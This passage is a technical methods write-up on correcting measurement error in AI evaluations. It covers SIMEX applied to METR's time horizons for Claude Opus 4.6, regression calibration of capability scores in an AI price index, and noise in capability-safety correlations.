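When failures are rare, labelling flagged answers from each model takes much less work. In the example that opens this section, about 38% of the first model's flagged answers are real failures, and 23% of the second's. Multiplying these shares by the flag rates gives 1.8% for both models, so the false gap disappears. With 100 labelled flags per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points. The 1.8% includes only failures the judge flagged, so the comparison still assumes equal sensitivity. At a failure rate of 2%, however, even a large difference in sensitivity has a small effect. The method is less suitable when failures are common and the judge misses many of them.

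Stratifying answers can make shared calibration more defensible. If a judge's specificity differs between models only because one model refuses more often, the evaluator can separate refusals from other answers, pool the labels from all models within each group, and correct each group using its own error rates. Shen and colleagues group answers by the judge's confidence for a similar reason. Each group needs enough labels of its own, and failures among refusals may be too rare to measure the judge's sensitivity. The evaluator should also check that, among answers in a group with the same human label, the judge's label does not depend on which model wrote the answer.

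An evaluator who can't do any of this can report bounds. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests that the judge's specificity lies between 0.94 and 0.97, with a sensitivity of 0.90. The first model's failure rate then lies between 0% and 2.0%, and the second's between 2.0% and 5.4%. The ranges meet at 2.0%, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the two models fail equally often. These bounds need no new labels, but they depend on the assumed specificity range being right. The 75% credible intervals that Shen and colleagues use to limit sensitivity and specificity would be a poor source for that range, because they describe sampling uncertainty for one model and not variation between models.

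## SIMEX applied to METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take skilled people, and those times are measured with error. This is error in an input, whereas a judge's errors affect the outcome of an evaluation. In March 2026 Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, used SIMEX to estimate how much the error in task times distorts the published figures. The analysis is a useful test of SIMEX because its assumptions can be compared with what is known about the task times.

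### The model and the task lengths

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. The current suite has 228 tasks, which range from about a second to more than 20 hours of human work. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a separate logistic curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β (log h − log t)

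Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model when Barry wrote, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

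METR measures most task lengths by paying skilled people to attempt the task and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. When it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate, as it does for 29% of the tasks according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The share is much higher among long tasks. In a reply to Moss's (2026) reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Barry wrote that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times.

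METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, but it keeps the recorded task lengths fixed. The intervals therefore do not account for any error in those lengths.

This error should lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest models, as in the invented example of task lengths, because the longest recorded lengths tend to be overestimates. If a model passes a "16-hour" task that would take most people six hours, the fitted curve crosses 50% at too long a task length. The error also flattens the curve, so it usually drops below 80% at too short a length. For example, a model that fails a four-hour task recorded as one hour can appear to fail at short tasks.

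### The SIMEX analysis

METR's note estimates the size of the error in timed runs from the tasks that several people completed. To estimate the error in experts' estimates, it compares them with the human times on tasks that have both. The table gives the results in natural logarithms of time.

| Source of the length | Standard deviation of the error | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One successful run | 0.78 | 0.61 |
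| Two successful runs | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Four successful runs | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Expert's estimate | 1.05 | 1.10 |

About 80% of single runs fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. A task with four successful runs has about a seventh of the error variance of one whose length was estimated. Barry assumed no error for the 66 shortest tasks, which METR timed differently. If the remaining timed tasks had two successful runs each, the estimated tasks would contribute about 70% of the suite's error variance.

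At each noise level λ, Barry created 200 datasets by multiplying the recorded lengths by lognormal noise, with λ times the variance in the table. He refitted the model to each dataset and described the change in the horizon with a one-parameter curve:

horizon at λ ÷ observed horizon = exp(cλ)

At λ = −1 the corrected horizon is the observed one times exp(−c).

This extrapolant is a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line undercorrected the slope in the invented example, but it suits the horizon better because the horizon depends on the inverse of the slope. There, the horizon is 2.5, 3 and 3.5 doublings above the average task at λ = 0, 1 and 2, and the line through these points gives exactly the true value of 2 at λ = −1. The line is also exact for the 50% horizon on an S-shaped curve of Gaussian form if the true log lengths and the errors are Gaussian and every task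 has the same error variance. METR's tasks don't meet the last condition, so the extrapolant is only approximate here.

The next table shows the corrected horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 with five types of curve.

| Type of curve | 50% horizon | Change | 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's standard) | 7h 38m | −36% | 1h 16m | +9% |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7h 4m | −37% | 1h 25m | +11% |
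| Weibull survival curve | 6h 49m | −39% | 1h 14m | +9% |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 7h 51m | −6% | 1h 30m | −6% |
| Local regression | no result | – | 1h 23m | +23% |

With the standard curve, adding as much noise as the data already contain lengthens the 50% horizon by 57% on average, judging by the size of the correction. In individual simulated datasets, the change ranged from zero to an increase of about 150%. The note's overall judgement is that correcting for noise could shorten the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible. For 80% horizons, it suggests an increase of about 20%, with a range of 0% to 50%.

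Noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. Thomas Kwa of METR had similarly reported in January 2026 that adding independent noise to the human times had a minimal effect on the original paper's results. That check is the first half of SIMEX, without the extrapolation. The result was reassuring for the models of the time, whose horizons were well inside the range of the tasks, but it does not cover models near the top of that range.

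A 36% reduction is 0.65 of a doubling. When METR updated its task suite in January 2026, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the correction equals about two months of progress. The same update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, so changing the tasks can affect horizons as much as correcting the task lengths. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is also well within the model's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

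### Why the fixed-slope model hardly moves

The fixed-slope model gives every AI model the same slope, β. Without noise correction, it puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, so most of the drop from 12 hours occurs before the SIMEX correction. The correction then lowers both the 50% and 80% horizons by 6%. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, so the correction must have left β almost unchanged.

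The common slope is probably less affected by noise because it uses results from every model. Weaker models go from passing to failing on short tasks, which have accurate times. The separate slope for Opus 4.6 depends more on long tasks, most of which have only an expert's estimate of the time they take.

Besides noise, a few unexpected failures on very short tasks also flatten the separate curve, because the logistic model predicts almost certain success on those tasks. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. SIMEX cannot separate this distortion from the effect of noisy task lengths, because it takes the shape of the curve as given.

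The fixed slope has some independent support. It predicted results on held-out task families better than any other curve in METR's note, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat the standard model on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. An analyst who prefers the model that predicts best should therefore expect a noise correction closer to 6% than to 36%. The choice of curve matters less after the correction than before it, since the corrected 50% horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes for all four curves that gave one.

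Local regression, which assumes no overall shape for the curve, sometimes gave no 50% horizon because its curve never fell below 50% in the noisier datasets. Opus 4.6's horizon is so close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite that the estimate depends partly on the shape the analyst assumes.

### Capping the longest tasks

Barry also tried a simpler check, capping every recorded task length at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, and Barry concludes that gross overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths are not the main cause of the results.

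The check supports that conclusion but provides little evidence about smaller errors. For example, it doesn't correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours. It also shortens tasks that take more than eight hours, which would lower the horizons even if METR had measured every length perfectly. The 10% to 15% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effect of noise.

### Heavy tails in the human times

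Barry's note models errors in timed runs as Gaussian on the log scale and describes the fit as reasonable. A later reanalysis, posted on a forum, found clear departures from normality. Differences between people's log times on the same task had a skewness of 1.09 and an excess kurtosis of 8.2, and a t-distribution predicted held-out times much better than a lognormal one. The true skewness may be larger, because when a task has only two runs, their residuals are equal and opposite, which hides any skew.

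Taking the geometric mean of n independent runs divides the skewness by √n and the excess kurtosis by n. Two runs reduce the skewness to about 0.8 and the excess kurtosis to about 4.1, and four runs reduce them to about 0.5 and 2.

The small-error expansion from the theory section gives a rough estimate of what remains. The two corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 under the standard model imply a β of about 0.77, so a typical error in a single run shifts the log-odds of success by about 0.6. The variance of that error can bias a success probability by up to 1.7 percentage points, and the skewness and kurtosis can each add about half a point. For the mean of two runs, the variance term is at most 0.9 points, and the skewness and kurtosis terms are about 0.1 each. Near the 50% horizon, one point of probability corresponds to about 5% of the horizon. The non-Gaussian shape of the timing errors should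 therefore move the horizon by a few percent at most, much less than the choice between a common and a separate slope does.

Heavy tails are a bigger problem for estimating the error variance. With an excess kurtosis of 8.2, an analyst needs about three times as many pairs of runs to estimate the variance as precisely as with Gaussian error. The figure of 0.78 is therefore less certain than it would be with Gaussian error and the same number of timed runs.

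These results concern timed runs only. An expert's estimate has a larger error, and it isn't averaged with others, which would make the error's distribution more Gaussian. The size of the error is also uncertain. In the discussion of Moss's analysis, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates fell within a factor of 3 of the human times. If the errors are Gaussian, this implies a standard deviation of 1.3 and a variance about 1.5 times the one he later used. But the human times in that comparison also contain errors. If the figure of 1.05 includes them and each task had two successful runs, the standard deviation of the estimates' own errors would be only 0.89.

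### Whether experts' estimates have Berkson error

Barry treats an estimate as the task's true length plus independent noise, which is classical error. But an expert who has no measured time for a task is predicting its length. If the expert predicts well, the true lengths scatter around the estimate, which is Berkson error. Tasks estimated at eight hours, for example, then take eight hours on average on the log scale.

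The difference matters because Berkson error does not move the 50% horizon on a symmetric S-shaped curve. Some tasks recorded at the horizon are really longer and some are shorter, and their effects cancel. The curve still becomes shallower, by about a tenth for an error of 1.05 and a β of 0.77, which makes the 80% horizon too short. If all the estimates had Berkson error, the bias that SIMEX corrects in the 50% horizon would come only from the timed tasks, which account for roughly 30% of the assumed error variance.

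The spread of 1.05 is compatible with either kind of error. METR could distinguish them by regressing log human time on log estimated time for the tasks that have both. A slope of 1 would indicate Berkson error, and a slope well below 1 would indicate that long estimates tend to be too long. METR could also use the fitted line for regression calibration of the tasks that have only an estimate, which doesn't require extrapolating to negative noise.

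However, people have finished every task in that comparison, while many of the tasks with only an estimate are ones that nobody finished. A calibration from the first group may not transfer to the second. Real estimates are probably a mixture anyway, since an expert may allow for typical delays but still misjudge a particular task.

### Failed human attempts

METR calculates task lengths from successful runs only, which probably makes some lengths too short. Suppose skilled people take a median of eight hours on a task and everyone has to stop after eight, so only the faster half finish. With METR's figure of 0.78 for the spread, the geometric mean of the finishers' times is about 4.3 hours. Their times are also closer together than the full group's would be, so the repeated runs make the measurement look more precise than it is.

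This error goes in one direction and grows with task length. SIMEX can't remove it because the noise that SIMEX adds and then extrapolates away is centred on zero.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas the SIMEX correction lowers them. If the two corrections simply multiplied, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be 6% to 18% below METR's figure, compared with 36% below it with SIMEX alone. This combination is only illustrative, because the two corrections use some of the same data and could interact.

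METR deliberately left out failed attempts because, Kwa explains, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Survival analysis would treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, so it would overestimate the length of some tasks. The right correction depends on why people failed, so the increase of 28% to 47% may be too large.

A systematic error matters much more than a random one of the same size, because it doesn't average out across tasks. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 if it affected all the tasks in the same direction. This would not change the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not affect the growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler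 tried.

An error that changes with task length could affect the trend. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short, and has asked METR for the data to check. Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most long tasks have no recorded human completion times, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

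### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

Two tasks can each take people two hours and still differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. This variation flattens the success curve much as errors in the recorded task lengths do, but it is not measurement error, because the recorded lengths are right. The flatter curve correctly describes how often the model succeeds on a random two-hour task.

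Moss fitted an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model. With this method, the 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly chosen task of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate was about 15 minutes.

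Moss first concluded that METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon and was therefore greatly overstating what models could do reliably. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve is closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits it to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure was typical but doubted that it was marginal.

Barry suggested that Moss's marginal horizon was so short partly because of the estimated task lengths. Moss's model treated every length as exact, so it counted errors in the lengths as differences in difficulty. Barry's Bayesian model calculated horizons only from tasks with human times, and its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

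A correction should therefore remove the error in the task lengths but keep the differences in difficulty. SIMEX can do this in principle, because it takes the error variance from human times and not from the AI models' results. Estimating the error from how widely success rates vary at each length would make the correction far too large. Moss found that a sizeable share of tasks are as difficult for AI models as ordinary tasks 22 times as long. A 22-fold error would be about three standard deviations even for an expert's estimate, so noise in the lengths can't explain most of the variation in success rates.

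Results on individual tasks also show how much difficulty varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its 50% horizon, and always failed another third.

### A curved relation between time and difficulty

METR's logistic model assumes that every doubling of task length reduces a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their Model 1 keeps a common slope but replaces log time with a flexible curve f that can never fall as time increases:

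log-odds of success = α − β f(log t)

Each AI model has its own ability α, while f and β are the same for all. Model 2 adds random differences in difficulty between tasks and between families of related tasks, and allows for repeated attempts tending to have similar results. Assuming independent attempts, the fixed-slope logistic model predicts that about 60% of sets of attempts at one task will be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%.

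The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in that range have roughly the same average difficulty for AI models, although some take people up to 15 times as long as others. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

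Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time. Both predicted better than the fixed-slope logistic model on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the curves were nearly the same. The flat region therefore changes the early part of the trend but does not help explain the 36% correction for Opus 4.6.

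Like METR's standard analysis, this one assumes that the human times are accurate. Noise in those times could create a flat region by scattering many tasks of similar true length across a range of recorded lengths, but it probably doesn't fully explain this one, which covers a fifteenfold range. If a group of tasks all had the same true length, 80% of single timed runs would fall within a sevenfold range, and 80% of two-run averages within a fourfold range. Noise may instead have blurred the edges of a real flat region.

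The analysis also suggests a way to compare AI models that depends less on task lengths. After rescaling, the abilities α from Model 2 match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Model 2's own time horizons do. In an item-response model, much of the information about each task's difficulty comes from the AI models' results, so errors in human times matter mainly when the analyst converts ability into hours. The analyst can skip that conversion if the only question is which of two models is better.

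### Estimates since March 2026

Barry hoped to follow the SIMEX analysis with simulations and a Bayesian model that includes the noise in task lengths. METR did not adopt a correction for its regular results in the following months. Its results page describes the same logistic method for the models added in April and May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the existing tasks.

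ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published in late November, propagated the uncertainty in human task times into the time horizon estimates. This widened the confidence intervals by 14% but did not remove the bias that SIMEX addresses.

In the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence from METR's evaluations of public models. The 36% correction for Opus 4.6 should not be applied to newer models or to a suite with different tasks. In the straight-line example, the bias in a model's log horizon is proportional to the distance between its true horizon and the average task. Adding longer tasks moves the average closer to the strongest models' horizons, which reduces their bias for a given amount of noise. But long tasks are the hardest to time, and if most of their lengths come from experts' estimates, the larger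 errors could offset some or all of that reduction.

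## Regression calibration applied to an index of model capability

Zhu's price index for AI services depends on an estimated capability score for each model. These scores are noisy, as task times are, so the index is a detailed test of regression calibration. Although the index measures prices, a regression of a safety score on the same capability estimates would have the same error in its input.

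The index tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. Zhu takes the posted prices of AI models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fits

log price = α + β × capability + month effect + scatter

where β, the price gradient, is the increase in log price for each extra standard deviation of capability. The month effects trace the price at constant capability. From one month to the next,

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

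The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs, while their average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months. The decline in the index therefore comes entirely from the second term, so any bias in β directly biases the estimated decline.

### The capability scores

Zhu estimates the scores with a model from educational testing. If model m gets a share s of the marks on benchmark k, then

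log-odds of s = a (θ − d) + ε

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and ε is Gaussian noise. No benchmark covers every model, so ten "anchor" benchmarks with results for both older and newer models link the generations. Zhu fits the anchors first and then holds their difficulty and sharpness fixed while estimating everything else.

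The 4,605 results cover 782 models, or about six per model. The standard error of θ has a median of 0.135 but ranges from 0.033 to 3.337, mainly because some models have many more results than others. Even if each model's error is Gaussian, the pooled errors have very heavy tails because they mix narrow and wide distributions.

The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful for the 89 results of exactly 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. Zhu moves them inward by 0.1 percentage points, which gives log-odds of about ±6.9. Halving the adjustment moves them to ±7.6 but changes the annual price decline by only 0.01, so the result does not seem to depend on exactly how extreme these values are.

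### Three treatments of the error

The simplest approach is to treat each estimated score as exact. If the error is classical, this makes β too small and the measured price decline too slow.

Regression calibration replaces each score with

μ + λ(estimated score − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the model's standard error, μ is the average score of the models that first appeared in the price data in the same month (its cohort), and τ² is the variance of true capability around that average, which Zhu estimates at 0.275. The correction leaves a model with the median standard error at 94% of its original distance from the cohort average, and the one with the largest standard error at 2%. Because λ differs between models, the method can handle the heavy tails that come from mixing good and bad measurements.

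Zhu's prespecified treatment uses plausible values, which are 20 random draws of each model's capability from the range consistent with its benchmark results. Zhu runs the regression once for each draw and combines the results. Because the draws do not use prices, they are unsuitable for correcting β. Each draw adds noise to an already noisy score, which flattens the gradient further. Jerzak and Jessee (2025) show in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* that the same practice in political science typically causes more bias than ignoring the error. Zhu acknowledges the problem and reports that the gradient with the draws is a median of 0.61 times the gradient with the point estimates.

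The table gives the median gradient and the annual decline in log price, with 95% intervals. The last two columns leave out six anchors that Zhu flagged for possible contamination, meaning that some models may have seen the questions in training.

| Treatment | Gradient, ten anchors | Annual decline, ten anchors | Gradient, six removed | Annual decline, six removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.48 | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |
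| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.43 | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.42 | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |

An annual decline of 0.89 in logs is a fall of 59%, and a decline of 0.34 is a fall of 29%. The intervals for regression calibration are too narrow because Zhu does not repeat the calibration in the bootstrap.

### Contamination as systematic error

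Standard errors do not account for contamination. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a benchmark score as the sum of true quality, a systematic bias that includes contamination, and random noise. In their model, a more informative benchmark reduces the noise but not the bias.

Zhu tests for contamination by checking whether models with the same estimated capability but different release years score differently on an anchor, after allowing for the bunching of scores near 100%. The test flags MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, six of the nine anchors with enough data. These flags are weak evidence of contamination because models from different years differ in many other ways. Comparing models released before and after each benchmark's publication would be more direct, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data.

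Removing the six anchors lowers the annual decline by 0.51 with point estimates (95% interval 0.30 to 0.74) and by 0.40 with regression calibration (0.23 to 0.59). Switching from point estimates to regression calibration lowers it by 0.14 with all ten anchors and by 0.03 without the six. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters about four times as much as the noise correction. With plausible values, removing the anchors lowers the decline by only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so an analyst who used only that treatment could have missed the problem.

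These differences measure how much the index depends on the six anchors, not how much bias was caused by contamination. If the anchors are sound, removing them discards good data, and the higher figures may be more accurate.

The exclusion hardly changes the ranking of models (the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.998), but it halves the gradient. This can happen because a regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. If one model costs 2.7 times as much as another (a difference of 1 in logs) and scores one unit higher, the gradient between them is 1. If a new scale puts them two units apart in the same order, the gradient is 0.5.

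Something similar probably happened here. The average capability gain over the 18 months barely changed (1.48 standard deviations with the flagged anchors and 1.55 without), so excluding them seems to have spread out models on sale at the same time without widening the gap between earlier and later months. A wider spread would also explain why the three treatments nearly agree without the flagged anchors, because the same noise is then small relative to the spread.

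Removing the six flagged anchors changes the gradient most in the early data. With point estimates, the gradient in the first 13-month window is 1.24 with all the anchors and 0.27 without those six. In the last window, it is 0.63 with all the anchors and 0.49 without the six. The capability estimates for older models depend more on the old benchmarks that the test flagged.

### Why calibration lowered the gradient

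In Zhu's results, calibration lowers the gradient from 1.00 to 0.82. Under classical theory it should raise the gradient, because it divides the slope by an attenuation factor below 1. Neither the paper nor its appendices explain the discrepancy.

Shrinking scores that were already shrunken does not explain why the gradient is too shallow. It would normally make the gradient too steep, and according to the appendix, Zhu estimated the scores by maximum likelihood, which does not pull them towards an average. A change of units does not explain it either, because the gradient multiplied by the capability gain does not depend on units, and this product also fell, from 0.96 to 0.82 a year.

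Unequal standard errors are part of the explanation. Zhu also tried shrinking every score towards one overall average instead of a cohort average. If all the standard errors were equal, this would only change the scale, so the gradient would be multiplied by 1/λ, the capability gain would be multiplied by λ, and the annual decline would stay at 0.89. The decline fell to 0.63, so the unequal errors must have caused the whole difference in that version.

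Unequal errors are harmless only under certain conditions. In *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025) study the practice in economics of shrinking noisy estimates of teacher quality and then using them as regression inputs. They show that shrinkage corrects the slope if the shrunken scores are good forecasts of the true values and the amount of shrinkage is unrelated to the outcome once the true value is known. The usual shrinkage formula also assumes that true values are unrelated to their standard errors, and *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) examines the case where they are related.

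In Zhu's data, the standard errors clearly vary with capability and release date. The median standard error falls from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, and it is about twice as large for 2024 releases (0.197) as for 2026 releases (0.097). The standard errors are probably related to price too. Older models tend to keep their launch prices while newer ones offer more capability for similar money, so at a given level of capability, the poorly measured older models are likely to be more expensive.

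Shrinking scores towards cohort averages can lower the gradient even when the errors are equal. Zhu's variance estimates imply that about two thirds of the true variation in capability lies between cohorts (0.55 out of 0.825). Within a cohort, stronger models cost much more than weaker ones. Between cohorts the relationship is much flatter, because new models enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. The overall gradient is a weighted mix of the two. Shrinkage narrows the differences within cohorts but keeps those between them, so the flatter relationship gets more weight.

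As a rough estimate of this effect, calibration would lower the gradient by 7% if the average price were the same in every cohort and λ were 0.8 for every model. A fall to 0.82 would require a λ of about 0.54, far below the 0.94 of a model with the median error. The cohort averages therefore lower the gradient but probably account for only part of the fall.

Both problems arise because the calibration omits variables it should include. The calibration model should include the error-free inputs of the main regression, which here means the month of each price, not the month in which the model first appeared. An analyst could shrink each score towards the average score of all the models on sale in the same month. If every score had the same standard error, this would multiply the gradient by 1/λ and leave the capability gain unchanged, as the theory requires. It would not correct for a link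 between price and standard error.

### The classical correction as an alternative

Chen and colleagues recommend the classical corrected slope, cov(W, Y) / (var(W) − σ²), where σ² is the average squared standard error. This estimator does not shrink individual scores, and it works even if the standard errors are related to the true values or the outcome, as long as the errors themselves are not. Hull and Kolesár (2026) similarly advise in *Shrink Responsibly* that shrinkage helps with decisions about individual teachers or schools, but that an analyst who wants a slope should estimate it directly.

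The plausible values allow a rough estimate of how this correction would change the price gradient. If each draw adds independent noise with the stated standard error, the drop in the gradient from 1.00 to 0.61 implies that the average error variance is about 64% of the variance in the scores. Only 36% would then be true variation, and the corrected gradient would be about 1.00/0.36 = 2.8. The quality-adjusted price would be falling by about 2.6 a year in logs, or 93%.

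That figure is too unreliable to use, because a few very poorly measured models probably account for most of the error variance. A model with the median standard error has an error variance of only 0.018. If the largest standard errors are even moderately overstated, the correction is much too big. Leaving out the models with the largest standard errors would show whether the corrections begin to agree. For now, even the direction of the noise correction is uncertain, because calibration lowers the gradient while the classical formula nearly triples it.

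Shrinkage can work well with more data than Zhu has. *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions* (2025) finds that regressing on scores shrunk according to their individual precision is reliable with tens of measurements per case and thousands of cases. Zhu has about six results per model and fewer than 800 models.

### Capability scores in studies of safety

Several recent studies relate a safety score to a capability score, generally without correcting the capability score for measurement error. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models and measured capability as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. This composite had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success on simulated customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. After adjusting for the composite, they found a correlation of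 +0.72 between resistance to jailbreaks and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks.

Wang and colleagues note that error in the capability tests can weaken such adjusted correlations, but they do not correct for it. Error in a control variable can also leave an adjusted correlation too strong, because the adjustment removes only part of the effect of capability. Neither problem is likely to matter much for the +0.72, since the composite's correlation with jailbreak resistance was only +0.08. The random error is probably small as well. A GPQA score near 50% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, while the models' scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so sampling noise accounts for about 7% of the variance. A larger concern is that MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and not tool use, which correcting for noise cannot fix.

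*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Correcting for noise in the ratings would not reveal a strong relationship. Even if a fifth of their variance were noise, the corrected correlation would be only 0.11.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots safety in biology against an average capability score and finds that the most capable models often have lower safety scores. But half of the safety score is one minus the model's accuracy on two tests of hazardous biological knowledge, so a more knowledgeable model loses safety points by definition, even if it refuses every harmful request. This overlap between what the two scores measure is a much more serious problem than random error in the capability score.

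Analysts who only want to predict one score from others do not need to correct for noise, because the scores they use for future predictions will be equally noisy. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, predicts results on economic benchmarks from the other benchmarks in a set of twelve. Several capability factors predicted the held-out results better than a single factor with linear methods, but worse with tree-based methods. If capability has several dimensions, a single index treats some real ability as noise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes factor scores that separate shared capability from the error specific to each benchmark, and examines whether they improve predictions for new benchmarks.

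When the goal is to estimate the slope on true capability, Jerzak and Jessee offer a correction that needs no standard errors. The analyst divides the benchmarks into two sets, estimates capability separately from each, and uses the correlation between the two estimates to estimate how much of the variation is noise. The correction has to allow for any standardisation of the score. If 64% of the variance in a score is true variation, the slope on the raw score shrinks to 0.64 of the true slope. Rescaling the score to a standard deviation of 1 raises this to 0.8, so the correct divisor is 0.8, and dividing by 0.64 would give 1.25 times the true slope. The two sets must also have independent errors. If a model has seen questions from both sets, contamination raises both estimates together and is mistaken for capability.
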